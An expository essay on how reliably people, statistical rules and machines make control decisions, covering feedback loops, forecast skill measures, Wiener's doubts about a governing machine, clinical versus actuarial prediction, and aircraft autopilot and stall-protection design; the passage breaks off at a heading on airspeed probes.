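# Which Control Decisions People and Machines Can Make Reliably, from Flying an Aircraft to Steering a Society

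## Control decisions, reliability and scale

A control decision is a choice of action meant to bring a system to a desired state or keep it there, such as trimming an aircraft, adjusting a patient's dose or raising interest rates. Delegation means letting a person, a written rule or a machine make such decisions, often without anyone checking each one. How much can be delegated safely depends on reliability, which is how often and how badly the decision-maker errs under the conditions in which it will work. It is not yet clear how much of that reliability remains as the system grows from one aircraft or patient to a whole society.

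Two targets in American law show the distance involved. Between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, air traffic controllers keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically. To fly there, under the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (2012), an aircraft needs an automatic system that holds its altitude to within 65 feet either way in level flight and calm air (130 feet for some older designs). The other target dates from 1978. The section of the U.S. Code entitled *Medium-term economic goals and policies respecting full employment and balanced growth* commits presidents to a goal of at most 4% unemployment within about five years. The annual rate was 6.1% in 1978. By 1982 it stood at 9.7%, and in 1983 at 9.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?*

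The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was fighting inflation in those years and brought it down from more than 13% in 1980 to roughly 3% in 1983, according to Steelman's *Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978 (Humphrey-Hawkins)*, so this was not simply a failure of control. The bank had two conflicting goals. It also lacked a target that an instrument can read, which every autopilot has. In 2012 its policy committee declined to set a fixed goal for employment, saying that the highest sustainable level shifts over time and may not be directly measurable.

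### The feedback loop

An autopilot and a central bank both work through a feedback loop, in which they measure a system, act on it, and measure again to correct the action. The usual teaching example is the household thermostat. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, describes one on a cold morning. It is 50°F outside, and at 6 a.m. the setting goes up from 55°F to 65°F. The thermostat measures the room temperature and, because it is below the setting, opens the furnace's gas valve. Heat enters the house faster than it escapes through the walls, so the room warms until it is slightly above 65°F and the furnace shuts off. The house then cools to slightly below 65°F, and the furnace starts again.

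A control loop measures, predicts, acts and measures again, and it can fail at any of these four steps. A simple thermostat does not compute a prediction, because its designer already predicted that burning gas would warm the room.

An accurate instrument can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. A thermostat in a living room with a fire burning turns the heating off and leaves the study cold. The textbook describes a co-author's house where new ovens were installed behind the thermostat's wall, and the study now gets cold whenever dinner is baking. An unemployment rate can mislead in the same way because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

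The textbook compares a controller that uses only current readings to a motorist in thick fog who can see only the road just in front of the car. Engineers use what they know about the future to act earlier. Electricity demand, for example, follows a familiar daily pattern, so a power station can raise steam before the demand arrives. But if the future differs from what the designer assumed, the controller will act wrongly before any measurement can reveal the error.

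Control can also fail because the action is too weak or isn't carried out. A furnace too small for the coldest day of the year will run continuously and still not keep the building warm. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the book that gave the study of control and communication its name, the mathematician Norbert Wiener describes a railway signalman pulling levers in his tower. The switches may have frozen, or snow may have bent a signal arm, so every switch and signal has a telltale that reports its actual position back to him.

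The second measurement carries a subtler danger, because the correction it triggers can be too strong or too late. Wiener notes that a badly designed thermostat can send the temperature of a house into violent swings. He compares it to a patient with an injured cerebellum who reaches for a cigarette, swings his hand past it, swings back too far, and never gets hold of it. A delay between an action and its visible effect makes such swings more likely, as in the aircraft case below.

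Why accept these risks? Because feedback lets a controller do well with very little foresight, and the textbook's model of a car's cruise control puts a number on the gain. Let *r* be the speed the driver wants, *y* the actual speed in miles per hour, *u* the throttle angle in degrees and *w* the slope of the road in percent. In this simplified car,

*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*.

A controller without feedback sets *u* = *r*/10 and hopes for the best. The speed is then *r* − 5*w*, so a car set to 65 drops to 60 on a 1% slope. A controller with feedback compares the actual speed with the wanted one and sets *u* = 10(*r* − *y*). Substituting this into the first equation gives

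*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*)/101.

The same slope now reduces speed by about 0.05 miles per hour instead of 5. A small constant error remains on the flat, which designers remove by shifting the setting. The controller has no information about the hill and only corrects the hill's effect on speed.

The calculation leaves out time by assuming that the car responds at once. In a real loop, engineers cannot strengthen the correction indefinitely, for the same reason that a public-address system squeals when someone turns it up too far. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to another control textbook, adds that feedback carries sensor noise into the system's behaviour. Still, the example explains much of the gap between the autopilot and the government. A controller can tolerate poor forecasts if it sees the result of each action within seconds, but it has to rely on its forecasts if it must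 wait months or years.

### Diagnosis, forecasting and intervention

The word "prediction" covers three questions that need separate evidence: what state the system is in now (diagnosis), what will happen if nobody acts (forecasting), and what will happen if somebody does (intervention).

A good diagnosis does not guarantee a good forecast. Wiener noted that meteorologists of his day could report that the sky over Boston was 38% overcast, but in many places could predict the next day's weather only crudely. A good forecast also does not provide the power to intervene. Astronomers can predict the more familiar movements of the heavens centuries ahead but cannot alter them. Their success shows that a pattern continues when left alone, not how it would respond to an intervention.

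People confuse a sign of a condition with a means of controlling it, sometimes dangerously. The Pearson textbook repeats a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300°. A supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated. The reading was an excellent sign of danger, but lowering it this way did nothing to cool the batch. People who use statistical methods can make the same mistake less visibly. A method may show that one thing reliably accompanies another, and its users then change the first and expect the second to follow.

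Claims about intervention are also the hardest to check, because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In 1981 Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee that the bank's policies offered the best prospect of eventually combining full employment with stable prices. Unemployment rose, inflation fell, and later in the decade unemployment fell too. These events are consistent with Volcker's argument, but they don't show what a different policy would have done. Medical trials estimate the effect of a treatment by comparing many similar patients, some treated and some not, but there is no second American economy to use for comparison.

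Skill at forecasting is not enough for control, and it is not always necessary where feedback is fast. Cruise control, for example, keeps a car at its set speed without forecasting the road.

### Three senses of scale

When people say that a method "does not scale", they may be referring to the number of cases, the number of interacting parts, or the length of time ahead.

A control decision can scale by being repeated in more cases. If ten thousand aircraft each hold altitude with their own control loop, and each loop works, the size of the fleet adds little to the difficulty of any one loop. However, an error rate of one in a thousand yields an average of ten errors in ten thousand decisions, and a flaw in a shared design is present in every aircraft that uses it.

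Interacting parts are different because each part responds to the others. Wiener drew here on game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed. He observed that the theory often gives a definite line of play for two players but usually leads to extreme indeterminacy with many, because players form coalitions and then betray them.

Choosing a chess move becomes much harder the further ahead a player tries to calculate, even though the number of pieces and the rules stay the same. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, Wiener estimated that the computers of the day could examine every possibility two moves ahead in the time allowed for a single move. Looking three moves ahead was an enormously larger task, because the combinations multiply at each step, and playing out a whole game of some fifty moves was hopeless.

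National unemployment involves millions of people reacting to one another over years, but it is a single case, which makes it hard to learn to control. Additional parts and longer time horizons mostly create more opportunities for error, while additional cases give a decision-maker more to learn from, although learning from experience is reliable only under certain conditions.

### Measures of accuracy

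A forecast that sounds accurate may be no better than a guess anyone could make. The remedy is a baseline, a simple forecast that a better method must beat, such as the long-run average or last year's value. Skill is how much more accurate a forecast is than the baseline, and one common way to express it is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline).

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

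A forecasting model's skill score depends heavily on the baseline, as the unemployment figures show. Repeating the previous year's American rate as the forecast for each year from 1979 to 1983 would have missed by an average of 0.86 percentage points. Forecasting the 1948–1978 average of 5.1% every time would have missed by about 2.8 points. An elaborate model with an average miss of 1.5 points would have a skill of 0.47 against the long-run average but −0.74 against the previous year's figure, so its users would have made better forecasts by repeating that figure.

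R² applies the same idea to squared errors, with the average outcome as the baseline. It is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A high R² on the data used to build a method is weak evidence that the method predicts well, because it may have fitted chance patterns in those data, so R² on new cases is a better test.

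Forecasts of events usually take the form of probabilities, and for these the standard measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. Take a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance on Monday, when it rains, and 20% on Tuesday, when it stays dry:

Monday: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
Tuesday: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

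The Brier score is the average, 0.065. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every day scores 0.25 whatever the weather.

Forecasts are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Calibration is desirable, but it isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

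No method can do better than its predictive ceiling, the best accuracy possible given the information used and the role of chance. Before a fair coin is tossed, no amount of computing can raise the expected accuracy of a forecast above 50%. The ceiling is much higher for someone who has glimpsed the coin after it lands, because they have more information. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether a method is poor or is good but close to a low ceiling.

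Wiener called the mean squared error the simplest criterion of a good prediction, "although by no means the only usable one". Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones, but an average can still hide a rare disaster. The aviation rules instead require operators to report every deviation of 300 feet or more from the assigned altitude.

### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's doubts

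The idea of extending the loop from machines to whole societies is as old as cybernetics. On 28 December 1948, a few weeks after Wiener's book came out, *Le Monde* ran a long article about it by Dominique Dubarle (Mathieu Triclot, *La machine à gouverner*, 2010). Dubarle was a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). In the article, reprinted in French in *Règne machinal* (Pièces et main d'œuvre, 2021), he asks whether one could build a machine to collect information on production and markets and work out the most probable course of events. He then considers a state apparatus, the *machine à gouverner* or governing machine, that would cover every political decision, perhaps for the whole planet.

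Wiener quoted the passage at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in an altered English translation. The translation omits economic phenomena, which were Dubarle's first example of regularity in collective life. It also changes what his machine was to take into account, which in the French included the *mesures* that can be taken at a given moment. In context, this most naturally means steps that a government could adopt, but the English has quantities that can be measured. The translation therefore describes a machine that forecasts, without the weighing of interventions that appears to be part of the version in *Le Monde*.

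Dubarle thought such a machine possible in theory. Anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a pilot under fire would probably be next, which showed that a machine could forecast human behaviour. The prospect of chess-playing machines showed that a machine could also choose a good move, within limits. A state with both abilities would become the best-informed player in every game, and could leave everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperation with its plan.

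But Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. The volume of information was an obstacle, and the instability of prediction was a greater one. Human affairs resemble games whose rules are incomplete and change over time, partly because the players react to each result. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just misjudged the election that returned President Truman. He saw only two conditions that could make the game stable, and found neither attractive. Either most of the players would have to be unaware enough for informed ones to exploit them, or they would have to be willing to hand their decisions to a few.

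Wiener replied that he thought the machine was too crude to take control of anyone by itself. He saw the danger in people using it to control other people, or governing by methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He had already expressed doubts about the underlying science in *Cybernetics*. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had urged him to apply his methods to the social problems of the day, but he declined. His reasons come down to two claims.

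One problem with social statistics is that good statistics need "long runs under essentially constant conditions", and societies change too quickly to provide them. Wiener saw little use in pooling figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process, or for rubber from before and after the motor car, because adding years with different conditions does not make the statistics more accurate.

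The other claim is that social scientists disturb what they observe. Astronomers cannot move the stars, and physicists see atoms only as averages over enormous populations, so studying them hardly affects the results. But an anthropologist's questions change the village, and "an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market". Wiener concluded that results in the social sciences could never be accurate to more than a very few decimal places.

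He argued for both claims from examples, without scoring any forecasts, and the claims imply different things about where control should fail. If short runs are the obstacle, forecasts should stay accurate wherever the same conditions recur over many cases, even when the cases are people, and become less accurate after conditions change. If disturbance is the obstacle, a forecast should become more or less accurate once people learn of it and act on it, an effect now called performative prediction, and longer records alone will not solve the problem.

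## Expert judgement compared with statistical rules

Wiener wanted long runs under constant conditions before he would trust a statistic. Expert intuition needs similar conditions to be trustworthy, because experts also learn from repeated cases. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached this view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) from opposite starting points. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it, often with success. Kahneman had started out assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he felt just as sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

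### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert must work in a valid environment, meaning one where observable signs have stable links to later events or to the results of possible actions. The expert must also have practised there for a long time, with quick and clear feedback. They regard intuition as a form of recognition, so the expert needs both a pattern to recognise and a chance to learn it.

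Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They could spot infants developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Stock pickers lack a valid environment, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class. A fire commander may lack only practice. For example, a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding may show signs of danger that the commander has never had a chance to learn.

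Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to pick out patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his hunches appear correct. Larrick and Feiler (2015) give a more ordinary example in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Managers see how the people they hired turn out, but rarely learn how the rejected candidates would have done.

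The argument could become circular if the only evidence for a valid environment is that experts do well in it. Researchers can avoid this by measuring, without relying on any expert, how well the available signs predict the outcome. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that the predictability of the task was an excellent guide to how accurately people forecast temperature and precipitation, and that the task mattered much more than the forecaster. The forecasters did about as well as a linear regression, a formula that adds up the signs with weights fitted to past cases.

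James Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they were studying different tasks. Those who found experts flawed had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, while those who found them impressive had looked at fields such as physics. He listed the features that tend to go with good and poor performance:

| Good performance | Poor performance |
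|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | The thing judged changes |
| Decisions are about things | Decisions are about behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| The problem is more predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
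| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks into parts | The problem does not break into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The experts who did well included livestock judges, grain inspectors, accountants and test pilots, while those who did badly included stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and college admissions officers. The features in the table are tendencies. Test pilots, for example, fit the first row poorly because little about a test flight stays the same. Decision aids may be as much a result of a field's success as a cause of it.

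Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because one job can contain tasks of both kinds. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Similarly, Larrick and Feiler note that financial analysts can estimate what a company is worth but cannot reliably predict changes in its share price. Experts often fail to notice when they have moved from a task they judge well to one they don't. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, so weak but consistent evidence can make people very confident in a wrong judgement.

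### Clinical and statistical prediction

An expert with real skill may still do worse than a formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinical prediction, in which someone weighs the facts about a person in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that there were about 20 such studies. The statistical method did at least as well in every one, after Grove and Meehl corrected a study that Meehl had originally scored in the clinicians' favour.

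In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students after interviewing them and reading an eight-page personal record, notes from an earlier interview and a range of test results. A formula used only an aptitude test and high-school grades. It did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men, for whom it accounted for 8% more of the variation in grades.

The largest of these reviews, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. A method counted as better only if its lead was at least about as large as the gap between 60% and 50% correct. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly level in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10%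 more accurate.

The formula's lead was modest, and nearly half the studies were ties. But in most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula have extra information. Clinicians with more training or experience did little better against the formula, and Grove and Meehl could find nothing that the eight exceptions had in common. When the two methods tie, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less to use. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

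The meta-analysis left out weather forecasting and horse racing, so its findings don't cover experts in every field. Kahneman and Klein read it as evidence about low-validity environments, where formulas are often wrong, but less often than people. They also expect machines to do better than people in highly predictable settings, such as an airport's transport system, where people can fail because their attention occasionally lapses.

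### The cost of inconsistency

A formula always gives the same answer from the same facts, but a person often doesn't. Suppose two tutors forecast students' final marks from the same entrance test and school grades, and both weigh these facts in the best possible way. One always reports the resulting forecast. The other adds 5 points to it on good days and subtracts 5 on bad days, and good and bad days are equally common.

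Take a student with a forecast of 60 who ends up with 68. The steady tutor misses by 8, a squared error of 64. The moody tutor says either 65 or 55 and misses by 3 or 13, so the average squared error is

(3² + 13²) ÷ 2 = (9 + 169) ÷ 2 = 89 = 64 + 25.

Mood adds 25 on average for every student, however large or small the steady tutor's miss. Now suppose that predicting the average mark for everyone gives a mean squared error of 100, and that the steady tutor's is 75. Then

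steady tutor: R² = 1 − 75/100 = 0.25
moody tutor: R² = 1 − 100/100 = 0.

The moody tutor knows everything the steady one knows, yet does no better than someone who gives every student the average. The moody forecasts do keep some value for ranking students. Their correlation with the final marks is 0.35, against 0.50 for the steady tutor's. (Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one.)

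Lewis Goldberg found evidence in 1970 that inconsistency makes expert judgement less accurate. Twenty-nine clinicians judged from personality tests whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic, and for each clinician Goldberg fitted a formula that imitated that person's judgements. Although the formulas contained no information about the correct diagnoses, 26 of the 29 were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians' judgements varied at random and the formulas removed this variation.

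### Equal weights

If consistency is most of the advantage, the exact weights in a formula may not matter much. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reported a test of this that he had carried out with Bernard Corrigan. They put the facts on a common scale, made sure each one counted in the right direction, and gave them all the same weight. These are the correlations between prediction and outcome:

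| Prediction | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Equal weights | Fitted formula, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

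Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every comparison. They also predicted better than the fitted formula on grades and faculty ratings, but did clearly worse on psychiatric diagnosis. The table holds less evidence than it seems to, because two rows concern the same 90 students and the 0.19 for the admissions committee is based on only 23 people. Dawes and Corrigan also tried random weights, which did about as well on average as the formulas imitating the judges. This suggests that the judges' weighting of the facts added little insight.

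Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones when there are few cases, because the fitting picks up chance patterns. Dawes's rule of thumb is that a formula needs 15 to 20 cases for each fact it uses before fitted weights do better. The diagnosis study had 861 patients for 11 test scores, while the study of grades had 90 students for 10 facts. A 2009 paper on investment by Victor DeMiguel and colleagues, which Harford (2026) describes in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, compared splitting money equally among 50 assets with calculating the best split from past returns. The calculation would need about five centuries of data to do reliably better than the equal split.

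Across the much larger set of studies in the meta-analysis, however, Grove and Meehl found that equally weighted sums did less well than fitted formulas, so equal weighting is best used as a baseline. It also requires someone who knows which facts to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

### The broken leg and other objections

Meehl supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they were too rare in the past cases to be given a weight.

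The example is convincing because the fact is decisive and easy to check. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. Say a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts right, and an expert reverses 10 of them. If the expert picks those 10 no better than chance, about 8 correct forecasts become wrong and 2 wrong ones become correct, leaving about 74 correct. The reversals improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. The clinicians in the meta-analysis usually had more facts than the formula but seldom beat it. However, one override that prevents a rare disaster barely changes an average, so these results are no reason to ignore a decisive fact.

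Some people are too quick to reject a formula because they can see its mistakes. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better than the formula.

Clinicians also object that their job is to change what happens to a patient, not just predict it. Grove and Meehl rightly answer that choosing a treatment already means predicting what will follow. But a formula fitted to past patients predicts what happens under the care they had, not under a different treatment. The studies therefore support using formulas more strongly for diagnosis and forecasting than for choosing an action.

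Critics also say that the comparisons favour tasks with tidy data, and this is partly right. Dawes's claim covers only cases where the clinician and the formula use the same facts, and where those facts can be coded as numbers. Kahneman and Klein add that a formula needs the right list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. A government steering a national economy has few similar cases and can't count on stable conditions.

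A statistical rule can predict better than experts even when it relies on experts' subjective observations. In 1941 Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' loose impressions. By Grove and Meehl's figures, the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff's own forecasts for about 45%. Dawes cites a similar result for 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors examined biopsies, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their recorded observations did predict survival.

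In both studies, a trained person first had to turn the untidy material into ratings. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, can now do much of that work by reading case notes, letters and interview transcripts and producing ratings for a formula to combine. This considerably weakens the objection about tidy data. The models may even detect the broken leg if someone wrote it down. But they don't create a reliable measure of the outcome where none exists, or keep conditions from changing.

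A language model that makes the forecast directly also loses some of the formula's consistency. Its answer can change from one run to the next, or when someone rewords the question, much as a person's forecast can change from day to day. Averaging several runs reduces the random error but not any bias the runs share. The model's accuracy therefore needs testing against both a clinician and a simple formula, on cases with known outcomes.

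## Flying an aircraft

Experts and formulas both depend on past cases to identify which signs matter. An autopilot depends on them far less, because engineers can calculate from the laws of motion how an aircraft will respond to its controls, then check the answer in wind tunnels and test flights. Instruments measure altitude and speed, and computers can correct an error many times a second. These conditions make flight control the clearest case of reliable delegation to machines. The two failures described below, on Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX, began with false measurements rather than faulty physics.

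### Holding altitude

*Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999) describes an airliner's automatic flight system as three nested loops. The outermost loop follows the flight plan and sets targets such as an altitude or a heading. The middle loop works out the pitch (the angle of the nose above or below the horizon) needed to reach the target altitude. The innermost loop moves the control surfaces to achieve that pitch.

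Suppose rising air lifts an airliner 40 feet above its target altitude of 35,000 feet. A computer calculates the aircraft's altitude from the outside air pressure, which falls with height and is measured through small openings in the fuselage. The middle loop subtracts the target altitude from this reading, gets 40 feet, and lowers the target pitch by a fraction of a degree. The inner loop compares the new target pitch with the gyroscopes' measurement and tilts the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. The nose drops slightly, the wings meet the air at a smaller angle and produce less lift, and the aircraft begins to sink. As the altitude error shrinks, the middle loop raises the target pitch again so that the aircraft levels off at 35,000 feet instead of sinking below it.

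The two inner loops correct the effect of the rising air without measuring it, as cruise control does with a hill. The outer loop needs more foresight to plan an efficient flight using information about the wind, and to start leveling off before the aircraft reaches a new altitude. The pilots work above all three loops, choosing the route by weighing weather, traffic and terrain. Kaliardos and Hansman argue that this weighing is too ill-defined to write down as rules.

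### The cost of delay

Every correction acts on slightly old information, because sensors, computers and control surfaces all take time to respond. Let *x* be the error, such as the number of feet above the target altitude, and let *τ* be the delay in seconds. In the simplest model, the controller corrects in proportion to the error as it stood *τ* seconds ago:

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* *x*(*t* − *τ*).

Here *x*′ is the rate at which the error changes and *k* is the strength of the correction. With *k* = 2 per second, a measured error of 10 feet produces a correction of 20 feet per second. Without a delay, the error would shrink as *e*^(−*kt*) for any positive *k*, so a stronger correction would always work faster.

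Delay sets a limit. To find it, look for the borderline case in which the error neither dies away nor grows but swings steadily, so that *x* = *A* cos *ωt*, where *ω* is the speed of the swing. Substituting this into the equation gives

−*Aω* sin *ωt* = −*kA* (cos *ωτ* cos *ωt* + sin *ωτ* sin *ωt*).

The two sides can match at every moment only if

cos *ωτ* = 0 and *ω* = *k* sin *ωτ*.

The smallest positive solution is *ωτ* = π/2. Then sin *ωτ* = 1, so *ω* = *k* and *kτ* = π/2. When *kτ* is close to zero, the loop behaves almost as if there were no delay, and errors die away. As *k* increases, errors cannot go from shrinking to growing without passing through a steady swing, which first occurs at *kτ* = π/2. The loop is therefore stable only while *kτ* is between 0 and π/2. The upper limit on the correction strength *k* is π/(2*τ*), so doubling the delay halves it.

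At the limit, the delay is exactly a quarter of the time a full swing takes. As the aircraft passes through its target altitude, the controller is still acting on the reading from the top of the swing, so it makes its largest correction when none is needed.

For a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit on *k* is π/0.4, or about 7.9 per second, and for 0.4 seconds it is about 3.9. Designers stay well below it. In this model the error settles without overshooting only if *kτ* is at most 1/*e*, about 0.37, so with a delay of 0.2 seconds *k* can be at most about 1.8 per second. At that value, less than a tenth of a sudden error remains after one second. A person who took 2 seconds to notice and react would need a *k* one-tenth as large, and the same recovery would take ten seconds.

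Real aircraft are harder to control than the model because the elevators first change how fast the nose is turning, then the pitch, and then the altitude. Each step adds lag and tightens the limit. But these delays are short and engineers can measure them, whereas delays in economic policy can run to a year or more.

### Automatic landing and stall protection

An automatic landing uses the same kind of loops with more precise references. Two radio beams from the runway mark the correct path, one showing whether the aircraft is too far left or right and the other whether it is too high or low. Near the ground, a radio altimeter measures height by timing an echo from the surface. At roughly 50 feet, the system begins the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent gradually, and closes the throttles. After touchdown, the left-right beam can guide the aircraft along the centre of the runway.

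An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute covers its last 50 feet in about four seconds, which leaves little time for a pilot in thick fog to notice a fault and take over. Systems for landing in the worst visibility therefore have duplicate channels, so the landing can continue if one fails. The airport maintains the radio beams that guide the aircraft and keeps vehicles and other aircraft from disturbing them. Automatic landing is reliable where people have prepared for it, and the pilots still decide whether conditions are within its limits.

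Flight-envelope protection restricts what pilots can do. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft flies safely. An aircraft stalls, and so leaves the envelope, when the angle at which its wings meet the air (the angle of attack) is too steep and they lose much of their lift. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France 447, explains how the Airbus A330 prevents stalls. The pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Under their usual rules, called normal law, the computers limit pitch, bank, load and angle of attack, so the aircraft will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back.

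This protection depends on the sensors. If the computers detect that the airspeed readings are unreliable, they switch to a set of rules called alternate law, under which the pilots have a stall warning but no stall protection.

### Preventing ground collisions

When an American F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The system combines satellite positioning with a digital map of the terrain. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

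The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions, but this is a forecast. The counts of saves don't show how often the system failed or activated unnecessarily.

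Whether an automatic system saved an aircraft is easier to verify than the effect of an economic policy, because the aircraft's path and the height of the ground are recorded, and the predicted crash is only a few seconds away from the rescue. The evidence is strongest when the pilot could not have acted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes an F-16 that rolled upright and recovered by itself after its pilot, who was from an allied country, lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre.

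The system also has to avoid interfering when fighter pilots fly low on purpose, which they often do. One of its design rules, quoted by Air Combat Command, is to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, but an automatic recovery can wait longer, so it interferes less. Before the system entered service, one test programme flew about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

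### One failure in a billion hours

American airliners must meet numerical targets for failures of their systems. The guidance for manufacturers, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ties the permitted probability of a failure to the harm it could do:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
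| Major | Significantly more work, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure can be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

The limit of one per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure comes from a rough calculation for Concorde and later British rules. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed there were at most 100 types of catastrophic system failure and divided that rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.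 The FAA has kept this limit because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe, but it does not treat the number as a target for the accident rate.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts instead. The result depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both channels, both will fail about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for common causes, such as wiring that runs through the same part of the aircraft.

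The targets also leave out pilots' errors, which the FAA does not consider feasible to quantify. Yet manufacturers may count on pilots to deal with a failure if this takes no exceptional skill, so the rating of a failure can depend on a judgement about how pilots will respond. That judgement was wrong in both of the following cases.

### Ice in the airspeed probes

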